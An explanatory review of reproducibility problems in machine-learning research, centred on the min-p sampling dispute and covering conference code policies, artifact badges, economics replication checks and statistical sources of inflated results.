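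Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested recently published methods under a common set of rules. Reinforcement learning brought only modest improvements, far below the large gains that many papers had claimed. These improvements were also prone to overfitting, which means that they didn't carry over well to other problems. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples, held up more consistently. The retest supported some of the reported progress, but the size of a gain, and sometimes the ranking of methods, depended on how the evaluation was run. The models in the study are now old, but one answer on a 30-question test still changes the score by more than three percentage points.

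### Assumptions built into the experiment

A paper can use good baselines and clean data and still mislead if its experiment doesn't resemble the situation it draws conclusions about. The position paper by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues gives the example of "model collapse". Several papers, including one in *Nature*, had found that generative models quickly get worse when each is trained on the previous one's output, and they warned that future models would suffer as AI-generated text fills the internet. The experiments worked as described, but some of them discarded all the earlier data at each step, which no developer has to do. When other researchers trained on a mixture of real and generated data, they found little or no degradation.

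Some of the people who wrote the position paper also did this later work, so they aren't neutral about it. The example is still useful because the code and arithmetic can be correct on both sides. The two sides disagree about which experiment is more like the future.

### What min-p sampling does

The best-documented recent dispute about a result of this kind concerns min-p sampling, a way of choosing a language model's next word. The dispute covers unequal tuning, selective reporting and noise in a single paper, and both sides have published enough data for readers to check many of their arguments.

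A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely token. Higher temperatures even out the probabilities, which makes the text more varied but eventually turns it into nonsense. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model has to complete a sentence about rainbows and the refraction of something. The word "light" has a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1 but 34.4% at temperature 3.

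To keep nonsense out, many systems discard unlikely words before the draw. Top-p sampling keeps the likeliest words until their probabilities add up to a fixed total, such as 90%. Min-p, which Nguyen and colleagues propose, keeps a word v only if

P(v) ≥ p_base × p_max

where p_max is the probability of the likeliest word and p_base is a setting, usually 0.05 or 0.1. Suppose the five likeliest words have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p at 90% keeps the first three. Min-p at 0.1 sets the bar at 8% and keeps only the first. If the likeliest word had a probability of just 10%, the bar would drop to 1%, and many more words could stay in. The idea is that the model should be strict when it is confident and permissive when it isn't.

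ICLR selected the min-p paper for an oral presentation in 2025, placing it in roughly the top 1% of submissions. It claimed that min-p produced better and more varied text than existing methods, citing benchmarks, ratings by people and by another language model, and wide adoption among programmers. A Stanford student then spent three months trying to improve on min-p and concluded that he could make almost any sampling method win by choosing which results to show. His colleagues examined the evidence and published a critique, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025).

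### The benchmark scores

The paper's main benchmark table compares methods at the same temperature. These are its figures for the Mistral 7B model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last row, which gives each method's best score at any temperature tested, combines this table with another in the paper's appendix.

| Temperature | No filtering | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6% | 36.1% | 35.2% |
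| 1.0 | 17.5% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Best temperature for each method | 39.4% | 40.0% | 40.3% |

At temperature 1.5, min-p leads by nearly 18 points. But somebody who wants correct answers wouldn't use that temperature, since every method does much better near 0. When each method is run at its best temperature, the lead shrinks to 0.3 points, well within the standard error of 1 to 1.5 points the paper gives for such scores. Even if every number in the table is reproducible, whether min-p looks better depends on which row one reads.

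The critics tested this on a much larger scale, using about 6,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. They ran nine models of different families and sizes, each before and after it was trained to follow instructions, with 31 temperatures, three seeds and six settings for each filtering method. Then they drew equal numbers of settings at random for each method and compared the best scores, so that no method benefited from extra tuning. According to Schaeffer's blog post about the critique, also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), the choice of method made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and top-p did better for the other three.

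When the critics showed these results to Nguyen and colleagues, the critics learned that their prompts had the wrong format for most of the models. The critics had copied the command from Nguyen and colleagues' public notebook, which ran without errors. After they corrected the format, the results were nearly the same, except that min-p now did better on two models from Google's Gemma 2 family.

Nguyen and colleagues defend the comparison at fixed temperatures in a revised version of their paper. They argue that people choose a temperature and stick to it, often because they want variety. That is a fair point about writing stories, but less so about school mathematics. They also measured both accuracy and the diversity of correct solutions, using 20 settings for each method, and found that min-p gave a better trade-off than top-p. This result is probably the best evidence for min-p, although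 it covers only one model and one benchmark. The critics' sweep doesn't refute it because the sweep measured only accuracy.

The sweep also stopped at a min-p setting of 0.3. The revised paper reports that Mistral 7B scores up to 44.1% with stricter settings, compared with at most 41.8% for top-p combined with another filter. But 44.1% is the best of 25 combinations, and such strict filtering removes most of the variety that min-p is supposed to preserve.

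### The human ratings

In the original study, 54 people rated stories from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. The paper said that min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings". The critics found three problems. The paper left out a third of the data, the scores for stories written with no filtering. The statistical test pooled all the settings, so it couldn't support a claim about each of them. In the written comments, more participants preferred the unfiltered stories than the min-p ones.

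Pooling mattered because half of the comparisons used a top-p setting of 10%, which usually leaves only one or two possible words. The three stories that it produced were therefore nearly identical, and participants gave them diversity scores of about 2. The revised paper's table of average scores makes it possible to see how much this contributed:

| Settings | Average lead of min-p over top-p, in rating points |
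|---|---|
| Low diversity (top-p at 10%) | 3.2 |
| High diversity (top-p at 90%) | 0.4 |

About 90% of min-p's overall advantage comes from the half of the study in which top-p had a setting that almost nobody would choose for creative writing. The critics tested the high-diversity half separately, comparing min-p with top-p and with no filtering on both ratings at three temperatures. Five of the 12 tests were significant at the 5% level, but only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests, as Schaeffer (2026) reports in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*.

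Min-p has the higher average in all 12 of these comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than 12 independent comparisons would be, because the same people rated the same stories throughout. For each combination of method and settings, everyone read the same three stories. If one method happened to produce three good ones, all 54 people would rate it highly, and adding more participants wouldn't make up for having so few stories. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for the diversity scores.

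They also found that the popular Hugging Face library they had used applied the temperature after discarding unlikely words instead of before, so the first study had not tested the method as the paper describes it. They ran a second study with different software, longer stories and more usual settings.

At temperature 1, the second study found only small differences between min-p and the best alternative. At temperature 3, text from top-p at 90% was gibberish and scored 1.2 for quality, while text from min-p at 0.1 scored 5.8. This confirms, as Nguyen and colleagues say, that min-p keeps text coherent at high temperatures. The critics reply that every method scores above 5.8 at temperature 1, so a writer would gain nothing by using min-p at temperature 3.

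The remaining argument for high temperatures is that they might produce more varied stories. In the second study, this argument depends on a single number, the diversity score of 7.80 that the revised paper gives for min-p at temperature 2, the highest in the study. Schaeffer says that the study's published data give 5.80. If he is right, the highest score is 7.10 for min-p, against 6.97 for top-p, a difference much smaller than the margin of error.

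### The AI judge and the adoption figures

For creative writing, the paper used a language model to compare each method's text with unfiltered text at temperature 1. A score of 50% is a tie. The critics found that min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as unfiltered sampling. They also found that the paper reported the higher of two scores for min-p (52.01% instead of 50.14%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.07% instead of 50.43%). The revised paper gives 50.43% for top-p. None of these scores differs significantly from 50%, because the margin of error is about 3.7 points.

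Min-p's most impressive score from the AI judge, 56.54% at temperature 1.5, is significantly above 50%. But a long table in the appendix includes what appears to be a second run with the same settings and a different seed, and it scored 52.86%. That is lower than the 53.18% the paper reports for unfiltered text at the same temperature. The main table includes only the higher min-p score. The difference between the two runs is small enough to be chance, so a fair summary is that min-p scored around 55% and its lead over unfiltered text is uncertain.

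The original paper also stated that more than 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p, with 1.1 million stars between them. The critics added up the stars of the leading language-model repositories and got only 453,000. Nguyen and colleagues withdrew the figures, explaining that they had searched GitHub for the method's name and picked up many false matches. Schaeffer calls the numbers "fabricated", but a careless search is enough to explain them. The revised paper instead cites the stars of the large libraries that include min-p as an option, which measures how popular the libraries are.

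The mistake affected how people judged the paper. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch report that three of the four reviewers and the area chair, who oversees the reviews, praised min-p's adoption. One reviewer considered it more important than the benchmark results. The inflated count helped give prominence to claims that the experiments didn't support.

### Where the dispute stands

Nguyen and colleagues corrected several errors and thanked two of the critics for helping to improve the paper, but they kept its conclusion that min-p "consistently outperforms existing methods in both quality and diversity". They add that other developers have independently replicated their benchmark results at medium and high temperatures. That claim is probably true, but it doesn't answer the critics' main objection, which is to the way those results compare min-p with other methods.

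Reviewers rejected the critique several times, according to Schaeffer, and at ICML 2026 they referred it for an ethics review because of its accusatory tone. The journal TMLR later accepted it. The ML Reproducibility Challenge, now an official track of NeurIPS, then selected it for its 2026 programme and gave it an Outstanding Paper Award.

The critics are right that the evidence doesn't support the broad claim. The narrower claim, that min-p damages text less than top-p does at high temperatures, is well supported by the min-p paper's own data, and the critics concede that there is weak evidence for it. It is still unclear whether this ever gives a user something that a lower temperature wouldn't. Schaeffer now states flatly that min-p doesn't increase diversity, but the critique concludes only that the evidence fails to show an increase and that new evidence could change that conclusion.

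Other researchers have built on the original claim. A 2025 NeurIPS Best Paper on the similarity of language models' answers tested whether min-p would make them more varied. With min-p, 81% of pairs of answers were still very similar, and the paper concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer objects that the test can't rule out better sampling methods as a solution, because nobody had established that min-p increases variety. An ICLR 2026 oral paper then presented a new method, p-less sampling, with min-p as one of its main baselines. A baseline with an exaggerated reputation can make the next method look like progress too. Schaeffer says that p-less sampling's advantage over top-p also nearly vanished on one benchmark when its authors tried more top-p settings (0.267 against 0.264 on the paper's combined measure of accuracy).

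### Why a very high score can be a warning sign

Weak baselines, data leakage and lucky seeds all push a paper's reported performance up. Bugs can push it either way, but researchers look for a mistake when a new method scores ten points lower than they expected, and may go straight to writing the paper when it scores ten points higher. The errors that remain in published papers therefore mostly inflate the results.

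An invented example shows how strongly this can affect the best results. Suppose the true margins in some field average 1 point, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and one paper in ten has a hidden fault that adds 3 points to its margin. Only about 1% of papers reporting a margin below 2 points would have the fault, compared with 88% of those reporting more than 5. Papers without the fault rarely have margins that large, so most of the top-ranked papers are faulty.

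The real proportion could be much lower. The example assumes a bell curve, on which large genuine advances almost never happen, but machine learning has had several. In a field where a new idea can really add ten points, a ten-point margin is less suspicious. A big gain is also less suspicious when it comes from a new source of data or much more computing power, which are obvious explanations, than when it comes from a small change to an old method.

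Civil-war prediction is the clearest real case. The field's most striking claim was that complex models were far better than logistic regression, but every paper that Kapoor and Narayanan found making this claim had data leakage. Rerunning the original code would have confirmed the published scores, so a reader reassured by runnable code would have become more confident in a wrong result.

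## What have checklists, badges and code policies changed?

Machine-learning researchers release much more code than they did before 2019, when the main conferences began to press for it. It is much less clear whether the code runs any better or the reported results are more trustworthy, because the conferences rarely check. The best evidence that stricter rules work comes from political science, where leading journals began to require data and code.

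### The NeurIPS 2019 programme

In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a code policy, a reproducibility checklist and a public challenge to reproduce its accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) describes the results.

NeurIPS expected, but did not require, code for accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. Authors could wait to submit it until the final version was due, after reviewers had made their decisions. The organisers had heard four main objections to any code policy: some data are confidential, some software is proprietary, some experiments need more computing power than most people have, and people who reuse code also repeat its mistakes. The table compares the NeurIPS policy with two others from about the same time.

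| Conference | Policy on code | Papers with code at submission | Accepted papers with code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may submit it | No figure | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Strongly encouraged, and a factor in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected with the final version, but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

A rise of about 25 points in a year is large, but the policy may not explain all of it. ICML, which attracts many of the same authors, had already reached 67% a few months earlier. Both conferences had new policies, so the figures are consistent with the policies working, but also with code sharing having become normal anyway. NeurIPS had no exempt papers to use as a comparison group. The submission figure is also too high, because it includes claims that no reviewer confirmed.

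When code was available, reviewers looked at it less than half the time. In a survey at the end of the review period, they reported 5,298 cases where authors had provided code. They had looked at the code in 2,255 of these (43%) and found it useful in 1,315 (25%). The survey had no question about whether they had run it.

The checklist included questions about how authors chose hyperparameters and whether they gave error bars, which indicate how much a score varies. All authors had to fill it in, but they could answer "not applicable". They gave that answer about error bars for 36% of submissions, although only 9% of submissions were mainly about theory. Judging by these answers, many researchers who submitted experimental papers probably still thought that error bars didn't apply to their work, even after answering a question about them.

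Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers. They didn't measure whether authors' answers were accurate, whether the checklist made results sounder or how useful the released code was in the long run. They are encouraged that 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful and that these reviewers gave higher scores. But a reviewer who likes a paper may also think better of its checklist, so the higher scores are weak evidence that the checklist improved papers.

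Most of the NeurIPS 2025 papers in the AuditOwl study had code, but it was rarely complete. Few of the repositories in Wolter and Veeramacheneni's survey had dependency files, which suggests that guidelines on what repositories should contain have had less effect than the call to release them.

### What the conferences require in 2026

NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to complete a checklist but still only encourages them to submit code. Submitted code should include training and evaluation scripts and a list of dependencies. Authors whose code isn't self-contained and executable must explain why.

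In the first question on the NeurIPS checklist, authors must judge whether the main claims in their own abstract and introduction match their results, including how far those results are likely to generalise, according to the conference's guide to the form. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" to some questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper. This is sensible, because authors who expected punishment for honest answers would have a reason to lie, but it also limits the pressure to improve.

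Reviewers don't have to read supplementary material, which is where authors put their code. They must judge whether the evidence supports the claims, but NeurIPS's reviewing guidelines don't require them to run any code. NeurIPS also forbids them to have an AI agent check submitted code unless it has approved the language model. The conference could run such checks itself, and at ReproRepo's average cost per audit, screening 27,000 submissions for broken releases would cost about $34,000.

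ICML encourages authors to submit code and promises that reproducibility and the availability of code "will be taken into account in the decision-making process". It used the same words in 2019. It also lets reviewers decide whether to open the supplementary material, so a reviewer could give a paper credit for code without looking at it. ICLR invites authors to add a statement about what they have done to make their work reproducible. None of the three conferences routinely checks that the code runs or produces the numbers in the paper.

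### What encouragement achieved in medicine

Code is much scarcer in medical research that uses prediction models, such as programs that estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* covers 3,967 articles that cite TRIPOD, a guideline on how to report such models, or its 2024 update, TRIPOD+AI. Only 482 of them (12.2%) shared code, and that count includes 102 articles whose code the researchers didn't verify. They downloaded non-empty source files for the other 380 (9.6%).

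The share of articles citing TRIPOD or its update, TRIPOD+AI, that shared code rose from 4.5% in 2016 to 15.8% in 2025. The original TRIPOD checklist has no item on code, whereas TRIPOD+AI encourages authors to share it. Among articles from 2025, 30 of the 101 that cited only TRIPOD+AI shared code (29.7%), compared with 42 of the 356 that cited only the original (11.8%). The difference of 18 percentage points (95% interval about 8 to 27) is unlikely to be chance, but it may have little to do with the guideline. Authors who cite TRIPOD+AI are more likely to come from machine learning, where sharing code is common, and they publish in different journals.

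Journals' own rules may matter more. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* reports code-sharing rates for 71 journals with more than ten articles each. In 17 of them, no article shared code. The four journals with the highest rates, between 53% and 71%, all give authors guidance on sharing code. One of them, *npj Digital Medicine*, reserves the right to reject a paper if important code is unavailable, and 57% of its 28 articles shared code. But these journals may also attract authors who would have shared their code anyway.

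Journals with high sharing rates did not consistently have better repositories. The researchers used a language model to assess 380 repositories, without running the code, and found that 37.6% specified their dependencies, 21.6% restricted the versions and 3.9% included tests. An earlier study that the review cites tried to run Python notebooks linked to biomedical articles, and only 5.3% ran from start to finish.

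### Artifact badges

Outside machine learning, many computer science conferences have a committee that tests authors' artifacts and awards badges to papers that pass. The ACM defines five:

| Badge | What it certifies |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The authors have put their artifacts in a permanent public archive. Nobody needs to have tested them. |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | Reviewers found the artifacts documented, consistent with the paper, complete and executable. |
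| Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | The artifacts are also organised and documented well enough for other people to build on them. |
| Results Reproduced | Another team obtained the main results, partly by using the authors' artifacts. |
| Results Replicated | Another team obtained the main results without the authors' artifacts. |

The new numbers must agree with the old ones within a tolerance that is reasonable for the type of experiment, and any difference must not change the paper's main claims.

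Usually, after a conference accepts a paper, authors who want a badge submit their artifacts and instructions to an artifact evaluation committee, often made up of doctoral students and other early-career researchers. Committee members first check that they can install the software and run a small example. If something breaks, they tell the authors, who can fix it. The members then run the main experiments, compare the output with the paper and decide which badges to award, but the paper stays accepted even if it earns none.

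This procedure directly tests whether code runs, and it probably also improves the code because authors can fix problems along the way. Pineau and colleagues mention that the database conference SIGMOD ran reproducibility checks as early as 2008, and that its organisers found the vast majority of participating authors considered the process helpful. This is evidence that authors were satisfied with the checks, but it doesn't show that papers became more accurate.

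A badge's effect would be hard to measure by comparing papers with and without one. Authors volunteer for the evaluation, and those who know their code is messy have little reason to do so. Papers with badges could easily be more reproducible even if the committees had changed nothing. A committee also cannot detect a weak baseline or data leakage just by rerunning the code.

### Journals that require code and data

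In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) studied what happens when journals move from encouraging researchers to share data and code to requiring it. They built an AI-assisted workflow that downloads a paper's replication package (its data and code), rebuilds the software environment, runs the code and compares the output with the estimates in the paper's regression tables. They applied it to 384 papers published between 2010 and 2025 in the three leading political science journals.

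During this period, the journals adopted DA-RT, an agreement among editors to require authors to share their data and code. The workflow could reproduce 29.6% of papers from before adoption and 79.8% of those from after. When a paper's package of data and code was accessible, the workflow reproduced its results in 237 of 251 cases (94%). Most of the failures were therefore due to missing packages, and the requirement probably helped mainly by making packages available. In another set of 92 studies that all used one particular statistical technique, the success rate was 87%, and Xu and Yang attribute the failures to incomplete packages.

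This still compares earlier papers with later ones, and habits and software changed over the same years. But a 50-point rise is too large to attribute to a general trend without evidence of one, and the mechanism is obvious.

Economics has gone further. Several of its leading journals have required replication packages for years, and the American Economic Association employs a data editor to review them. Vilhuber, who held the post, reports in *Transparency and Reproducibility in Economics* that by 2022 the data editor had reviewed more than 1,000 articles and worked with their authors to improve the packages.

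In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language-model workflow on 4,452 packages from five top economics journals. The workflow repeated the original calculations. For 3,460 articles (78%), it flagged differences between its output and the findings published in the article or its online appendix.

The 78% includes every article with a flagged discrepancy, whether in the main result or in a minor appendix table, so it doesn't measure how many articles reach wrong conclusions. An economics article can contain hundreds of numbers, so even a low error rate affects most articles. If each number independently had a 1% chance of a discrepancy, an article with 150 numbers would have a 78% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78). If a discrepancy arose because the authors uploaded the wrong version of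 a file, the published number may be correct. The workflow can also produce errors. Schwartz and colleagues are still improving it, and they hadn't finished the calculations for the appendices when they published.

Other checks of economics papers used different criteria and got very different results:

| Check | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues | 4,452 | Discrepancy flagged in the article or appendix for 78% |
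| Brodeur and colleagues | 110, including some in political science | Over 85% fully reproducible by rerunning the code; coding errors in about 25% |
| Refine, for *The Economist* | 100 | 4,158 issues in total; a grave error in one paper in ten |

In *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, Brodeur, Mikola, Cook and colleagues (2024) found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, excluding minor problems such as missing software packages. The results were usually reproducible anyway, which confirms that a rerun can succeed on faulty code. The journals that published the studies enforce a data policy, so Brodeur and colleagues (2026) warn that the sample might give an "optimistic upper bound" on reproducibility.

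Refine, a company that sells research checks, used several AI models and one human reviewer to examine recent papers from the top five economics journals. Cowen (2026) quotes the results in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*. The reviews found an average of about 42 issues per paper, but many concerned interpretation or inconsistencies between tables and text. One paper in ten had grave errors. That figure is probably a better guide to how often something important is wrong, although it comes from a quick human check of what the AI models had flagged.

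Schwartz and colleagues also tested how fragile the results of 1,908 articles were by removing small amounts of data and recalculating the estimates. In 963 articles, removing a single unit changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. This may be less serious than it sounds, because an estimate near zero can easily double or change sign without affecting the paper's conclusion. But the test does show that people can use working code for more than confirming the original number.

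The economics studies suggest that requiring researchers to release replication packages lets others check papers but doesn't ensure that the papers are correct. The studies can't measure how much the requirement improved accuracy, because Schwartz and colleagues had no comparable group of papers without packages. Many of the packages they studied also predate the American Economic Association's reviews, which began in July 2019.

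Machine-learning conferences could copy the requirement more easily than the checks, because many economics calculations run on an ordinary computer, whereas rerunning all the experiments in a machine-learning paper often costs thousands of dollars. A conference could still require authors to include the trained weights and the evaluation script, so that reviewers could at least repeat the final scoring.

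### The ML Reproducibility Challenge

Most checking in machine learning happens after publication, if at all. The longest-running organised effort is the ML Reproducibility Challenge, which began with papers submitted to ICLR 2018. The organisers chose ICLR because its submissions were public during review and the timing suited university courses. Many participants were graduate students who did the work as their final project.

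At first, participants in the reproducibility challenge could end up checking papers that the conference later rejected. The NeurIPS 2019 edition covered only accepted papers and began after the final versions were due, so participants could use any code that the authors had released. From 2020, the challenge covered several conferences at once. According to *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022* (Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues, 2023), participants in the 2022 edition submitted 74 reports, and the organisers published 45 of them in the journal *ReScience C*.

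In 2026, the challenge became an official NeurIPS track. Authors must first get their study accepted by the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR). The organisers then check mainly that it fits the track's scope, which includes both successful and failed reproductions. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* recommends sharing code but doesn't require it. Accepted papers count as TMLR publications and don't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings.

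The share of failed reproductions in the ML Reproducibility Challenge can't be treated as a failure rate for the field, because participants choose their own papers. A student with one term and one graphics processor will avoid a paper that needs a large cluster or has no code. Participants may also test only some of a paper's claims. The 16 studies in the 2026 programme include two of one paper on fairness in recommendations and two of another on interpreting neural networks, so those papers count twice.

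Unfinished attempts are an even bigger problem. Participants signed up to reproduce 173 papers from NeurIPS 2019, but the organisers reviewed only 84 reports. Suppose each report covered a different paper and 60 of the 84 confirmed the original results. The success rate would be 71% among the reports. Among all 173 papers, it could be from 35%, if every unreported attempt would have failed, to 86%, if every one would have succeeded. People may drop out because they can't get the method to work, or because they get busy with other courses.

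Reviewers then select which reports to publish, and may reject a report because it is badly done or uninteresting, whatever its result. Pineau and colleagues also decline to give papers a "reproducibility score", because most of the reports are too nuanced to reduce to one. The challenge provides better evidence about individual papers than about machine learning as a whole.

### The proposal for a refutations track

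Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, some of whom wrote the critique of min-p sampling, want conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. They chose this name over "Reproducibility" because they also want the track to cover critiques of reproducible results that rest on a weak baseline or an unrealistic assumption.

They argue that conferences can't avoid accepting flawed papers. Reviewers are unpaid, have a few weeks to finish their reviews, and make inconsistent decisions. In an experiment at NeurIPS 2014, two groups of reviewers independently assessed the same tenth of the submissions, and one group rejected 57% of the papers the other accepted. Journals can publish corrections or force a retraction, but the big machine-learning conferences generally leave it to authors to correct their own work. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication for violations of its ethics code, which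 don't include honest mistakes.

Critics therefore often turn to blogs and social media, where other researchers may never see their findings. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues give the example of Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers. The Doc2Vec paper has nearly 14,000 citations, yet one of its two authors has publicly said that the other's results weren't reproducible. Readers have to piece this together from comments around the internet. Even a formal critique may get little attention, as with one in the online journal *Distill* that has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises.

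Under the proposal, reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and about an important part of an influential paper. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to their paper. The proposal is modeled on the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, which the conference set up because such work had struggled under the ordinary reviewing criteria.

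One objection is that conferences already accept good critiques. For example, the 2021 study that questioned progress in deep reinforcement learning won an award. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reply that critiques are usually harder to get accepted, because reviewers either don't care about the criticised paper or have a connection to it. They admit that their evidence is largely anecdotes and personal experience, and nobody has compared acceptance rates for critiques and other papers of similar quality.

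A special track might also encourage petty or hostile submissions. The proposed criteria exclude nitpicking and personal attacks, but people can disagree about when criticism becomes an attack, as they did over the min-p critique.

Critiques can also be wrong. The position paper cites researchers who disputed another team's claim to have made image classifiers resistant to manipulated inputs, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their conclusions. In the ICML 2026 reproduction challenge, reviewers overturned several findings that a paper's claims were false. Both cases support giving the original authors a formal role in reviewing critiques, since they are often the quickest to notice a mistake. But they also have the most to lose from a correct critique, so they shouldn't decide whether it is published.

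The 2026 reproducibility track meets part of the demand. It covers whether claims generalise as well as whether others can reproduce them, and its programme includes the min-p critique. But its rules don't provide for linking a critique to the original paper, and authors must first have their work accepted by TMLR. The NeurIPS main track also has a category for negative results, but the finding must be surprising and change how researchers think about an important question. A careful demonstration that somebody tuned a baseline badly might not qualify, because it would surprise few people in the field.

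## What else could explain a link between good code and good results?

Groups with more money may write better code and also get higher scores, so good code and good results can go together even if neither affects the other. Money would then be a confounder, a factor that influences both. A link can also come from authors' decisions about which code to release, from later repairs to the code, or from the way researchers choose papers to study. Some of these explanations predict instead that papers with better code will report weaker results.

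### What a reported score consists of

It helps to treat a reported score as the sum of three parts:

R = T + B + N

A reported score, or margin over a baseline, (R) is the sum of true performance (T), bias (B) and noise (N). True performance is the average the method would get in a fair test repeated with many seeds and many test questions. Bias is an error that shifts the score in the same direction in every run, such as data leakage or a badly tuned baseline. Noise is the luck of a particular seed and set of questions. A reported margin of 4 points might be made up of a true margin of 2, another 1.5 from a badly tuned baseline and 0.5 from a lucky seed. A rerun with the original seed and data would reproduce all 4 points, so it can't show how much came from each source.

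Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. If Q is code quality, its covariance with the reported score is also a sum:

Cov(Q, R) = Cov(Q, T) + Cov(Q, B) + Cov(Q, N)

Each term can be positive or negative. Skilled researchers may produce both better methods and better code, but a system with a record score may also have disorganized code. Automated tests can catch a data leak, but a pipeline that is easy to run also makes it easy to try hundreds of settings on the test data. Good code also makes it easier to run 50 seeds, whether the researcher then reports the average or only the best result. In the table, the numbers are invented and "error" combines bias and noise.

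| How papers with good code differ | Good code: true margin + error | Poor code: true margin + error | Difference in reported margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods, same error | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | +1 |
| Same methods, more tuning on the test data | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | +1 |
| Same methods, fewer mistakes | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | −1 |

Papers with good code are as accurate as the others in the first case and less accurate in the second, but a study of reported margins couldn't tell these cases apart. In the third case, papers with good code are more accurate and report smaller margins. The sign of the correlation between code quality and reported margins therefore doesn't show whether good code goes with reliable numbers.

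Bias seems to be common in papers that propose a method. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews work on SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare category to help a model learn to recognise it. Of 69 studies that propose a method, 68 report that their method is the best overall. Yet whenever a later study tests one of these methods, it ranks that method below its own. The only study that reported no advantage over simple baselines was also the only one that registered its protocol in advance. Research on code quality couldn't use claims to be the best as its measure of performance here, because almost every study makes that claim.

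*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) suggests a reason besides unequal tuning: authors may leave out the strongest competitors, consciously or not. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) tested four new methods using the experimental design of a different study, and three did worse. The paper warns that four methods are too few for a general conclusion.

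Noise would average out to zero if every researcher reported a single run, but researchers and readers both pick winners. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that even if the data are clean and each model takes the test once, sorting models by score selects lucky ones along with able ones. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement when someone tests K variants on fresh data and keeps the one with the largest measured gain:

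overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and κ is the factor from the earlier lucky-seeds example, about 1.54 for the best of ten and 2.51 for the best of 100. With σ at 1 point and h² at 0.5, the best of ten variants looks 0.77 points better than it is, and the best of 100 looks 1.25 points better. A group whose code is good enough to test 100 variants instead of ten therefore inflates its score by about half a point more, though in this example it also finds a variant that is truly better by the same amount.

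A harmful change can also look like an improvement. If a change lowers the true score by one point and the noise has a standard deviation of one point, the change will appear to help about 16% of the time. In those cases, its measured effect is too high by 1.53 points on average, so it appears to add about half a point. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested 11 open-weight language models and found that the winning configuration's reported score was consistently above a reference estimate.

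### Money and fame

Suppose a researcher collects 200 papers, half from well-funded groups and half from small ones. Well-funded groups can pay engineers, so more of their code runs, and they can afford larger experiments, so their methods beat the baselines by more. Even if papers with runnable code do no better than the rest within each group, the full sample will show a link between runnable code and larger gains.

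| | Runnable code | Code that doesn't run |
|---|---|---|
| Well-funded groups | 80 papers, mean gain 4 points | 20 papers, mean gain 4 points |
| Small groups | 20 papers, mean gain 2 points | 80 papers, mean gain 2 points |
| All papers | 100 papers, mean gain 3.6 points | 100 papers, mean gain 2.4 points |

The mean for runnable code is (80 × 4 + 20 × 2)/100, or 3.6. A researcher who ignored funding would report that papers with runnable code gain 1.2 points more, although code has no effect in either funding group. The overall gap could even hide a negative effect. If papers whose code doesn't run gained half a point more than the table shows, runnable code would go with smaller gains in both groups, yet papers with runnable code would still lead by 0.7 points overall.

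Data on funding suggest that the confounding may run the other way. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that at NeurIPS 2021, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. But companies have reasons to keep code private. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, 69 came with code, and the odds of release fell as the share of industry authors rose. The paper estimates that about 81% of purely academic teams release code, compared with about 49% of purely industrial teams. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval for the industrial teams' odds of release that runs from a twentieth to nine tenths of the academic teams' odds.

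With these release rates, the link between code and gains in the worked example reverses. If 100 industry papers gain 4 points on average and 100 academic papers gain 2, and 49 of the industry papers and 81 of the academic papers have code, then the papers with code gain 2.8 points on average and the others gain 3.5, though code still has no effect within either group.

An institution's rank and an author's prominence may also affect code quality differently. In Chu and colleagues' study of safety benchmarks, higher-ranked institutions had more maintainable code, but the most prominent authors did not.

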